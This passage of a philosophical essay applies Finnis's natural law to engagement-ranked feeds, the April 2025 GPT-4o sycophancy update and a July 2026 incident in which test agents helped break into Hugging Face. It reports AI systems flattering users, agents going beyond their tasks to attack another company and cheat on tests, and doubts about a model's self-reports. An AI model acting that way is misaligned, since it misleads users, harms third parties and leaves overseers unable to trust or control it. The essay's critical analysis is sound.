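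Engagement is not one of Finnis's basic goods. A company wants it for what it leads to, such as advertising revenue, and a user's click may or may not reflect anything worthwhile. Ranking by engagement most obviously threatens friendship, at least in its weakest form of peace between people. A ranking formula that predicts only engagement has no term for that peace, so it will promote a quarrel whenever the quarrel attracts more replies.

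The designers may have had a decent reason for choosing engagement. Platforms record clicks constantly but seldom learn what users say they want, so engagement is the easiest thing to predict. The study measured tweets, not how Twitter's staff made decisions, so it can't show whether the designers ignored the effect on other goods. But a company that knows of these findings and still measures only engagement has less excuse than one unaware of them.

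Asking users what they want is an obvious remedy, and Milli and colleagues simulated it. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The proportion of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed.

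Finnis's view allows that satisfying people's wishes can leave a good out. He thinks it reasonable to maximize the satisfaction of preferences in a wide range of cases, but says one should discount some preferences, such as a sadist's. Enjoying insults aimed at one's opponents is a much milder fault, and a platform that refused to show any political insult would soon be censoring ordinary argument. Milli and colleagues tried a more modest approach, favouring the less hostile of two tweets when a person wanted both equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the selection with tweets from the reader's own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so the method might work differently on a whole platform. Still, designers could make some allowance for peace between people without first deciding how much it is worth compared with everything else.

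### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written, a chatbot composes its own replies, so a badly chosen reward can affect what it tells people about their own lives. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

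When OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning, it rates their replies with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As with the weights in the nursing home's formula, a shift in the balance was enough to change the model's behavior, even though nobody had told it to maximize approval or removed its other goals.

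*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's earlier post, describes the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. In Finnis's terms, a thumbs-up mostly records that a reply pleased someone. A user who is told that a foolish business plan is brilliant gets pleasure but not knowledge. A chatbot that never says anything unwelcome is also a poor substitute for a friend, since friends sometimes do.

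OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and the company's written principles for its models discouraged it. Before release, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the release process had no specific test for flattery, the other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

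The company had noted the good of honest advice but had given nobody a way to stop a release to protect it. Finnis makes a similar point about people who claim to have calculated the best consequences. He argues that their conclusion never really comes from the calculation, and often comes from an objective they had already chosen. Here the trial mostly measured whether users liked the model, so it could hardly have produced a result that counted against flattery.

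ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit them all. Most users could switch to another product or ask a friend, so they did not depend on the company as children depend on a parent. But OpenAI also found that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and concluded that it had "a responsibility to adjust". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a release, even when trials with users went well. This would give real weight to goods that user approval does not measure, provided that someone does stop a release when it is inconvenient. This account comes entirely from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment.

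### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity problems. Hundreds of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway.

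Giving an AI agent a narrow target limits what counts as success, but not how the agent may pursue it. Passing a test is as narrow an aim as winning at chess, but a chess engine can only choose chess moves, however many positions it examines, while an agent's options include much of what a person can do with a computer.

The subject of the test matters much less than what the system can do. OpenAI said that agents had also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one involving a protein database, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους και «επιτέθηκαν»*, a Greek news report. A protein-structure predictor can get a protein wrong, but it can't look for another way to score well.

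Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some of the agents took part in experiments that would make them fail their own tasks so that the group could learn. The agents were therefore not simply optimizing their own scores. Like the language models that gradually began maximizing in long simulations, they don't fit neatly into any theory of what a machine pursues.

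The most obvious objection to the break-in is that it wronged the people at Hugging Face, and Finnis's requirement of fairness between persons covers that better than his second requirement, the ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods. The second requirement is relevant to the purpose of the test. OpenAI tests its agents to find out what they can do, so the score has value only as a source of knowledge. An agent that passes by deceiving the scorer raises its score but leaves its developers knowing less than if it had failed.

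OpenAI answered for the agents in the sense that it ran the test, invited outside investigators, and afterwards slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring. But even the investigators had trouble finding out what happened. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the enormous record, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if its reports had been deceptive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether particular training reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

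### Power, discretion and someone who answers

Finnis gives no criterion for machines, but these cases suggest one that follows from his emphasis on people in charge. Pursuing a single objective comes to violate the ban on arbitrary preference as a system gains power over other basic goods and freedom to choose its means, while nobody is accountable for those goods.

| System | Power over other goods | Discretion about means | Who answers for those goods |
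|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Almost none | Only over moves | Hardly anyone needs to |
| Protein-structure predictor | Little, except through people who use its results | None beyond the prediction | The laboratory and its users |
| Engagement-ranked feed | Some, over what many people read and feel | Which posts to show | The platform, if it measures more than engagement |
| GPT-4o after the update | Considerable, through personal advice | Wide, but only in what it writes | OpenAI, which had no test for flattery |
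| Agents in July 2026 | Considerable, once they could reach other computers | Very wide | OpenAI, with difficulty |

The spring gun is a difficult case for this criterion because it had the power to kill but no discretion. It fired at whoever touched the wire. A nursing home could similarly end all visits whenever anyone has a cough. Its software would have no discretion in applying that rule, but the residents would still lose their friends' company. Discretion therefore can't be necessary for a violation.

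Discretion matters because it makes it harder for people to answer for the goods a system can affect. People who set a fixed rule can work out beforehand what it will do, and have no excuse for not trying. If they let a system find its own means, they can't list them all in advance, so they have to limit what the system can reach, watch it while it runs, and be ready to stop it. The system's power determines how much is at stake, but the violation is people's failure to answer for those goods.

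A heart monitor has one job, which is to sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat becomes irregular. It does not need to detect that the patient is frightened or that nobody has come to see him, because a nurse notices these things. If the hospital dismissed its nurses and used the monitor alone to decide who needed attention, the software would be the same, but the hospital's plan would now leave out goods such as friendship.

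The named person in charge must also be able to find out what the system is doing to the other goods, and have the authority to change it. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had some of this knowledge, but their doubts did not stop the release. OpenAI had the authority after the July break-in, but found it hard to get the knowledge.

The criterion has no precise threshold, so two people could accept it and still disagree about whether a particular feed breaks the requirement. Finnis's own standard of reasonable allowance is just as imprecise. But people applying the criterion could check relevant facts, such as whether the platform has ever measured hostility and whether anyone there has the authority to change the ranking because of it.

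### Whether tools pass too easily

A critic might object that this exempts tools from the requirement without testing them. If a chess engine can't violate the requirement because it doesn't choose freely, then on Grisez and colleagues' account, the paperclip maximizer can't violate it either. We would learn nothing about machines from a requirement that every machine satisfies automatically.

Finnis's ban on arbitrary preference among basic goods doesn't apply to a chess engine, so the engine can't satisfy it. But people can use the ban to judge a plan that gives a machine's objective a certain role. A reasonable person can adopt the objective of winning at chess for an evening, because it leaves everything beyond the board to other objectives. A paperclip maximizer's objective determines what happens to everything the machine can reach, so it has the role that a plan of life has for a person,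 and no reasonable person could adopt it in that role.

The objection identifies a real danger, that a company could call any system a tool to avoid scrutiny. But the label shouldn't help the company, because if an agent is only a tool, its actions are its owners' actions, and they can't also say that the agent made the decision.

### A rule that binds only people

The opposite objection is that a rule for people can't restrain a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes natural law as a standard for human action. No machine has to apply that standard, and an agent trying to pass a test won't stop just because it is breaking Finnis's rule.

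Although the second requirement doesn't bind a machine, it can affect one through the people who write its objective, restrict its means, and decide whether to run it, just as building regulations make bridges safer by binding engineers. This works best before the machine starts. By the time the agents in July had found means that their developers had not intended, a duty to consider other goods could only help people decide how to respond.

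Dividing the duty among many people also makes it easy for each of them to leave it to someone else. An engineer may assume that the testers will look for flattery, while the testers assume that the user trial will reveal it. The Vatican note recommends subsidiarity, the principle that the smallest group able to deal with a matter should do so, and includes individual users and families among those who should respond. Someone who finds that a feed is making him despise his neighbours can close it, and Finnis would expect him to. The nursing home resident has no such control over the system that sets her visiting hours, so the manager has to ask how it affects her friendships.
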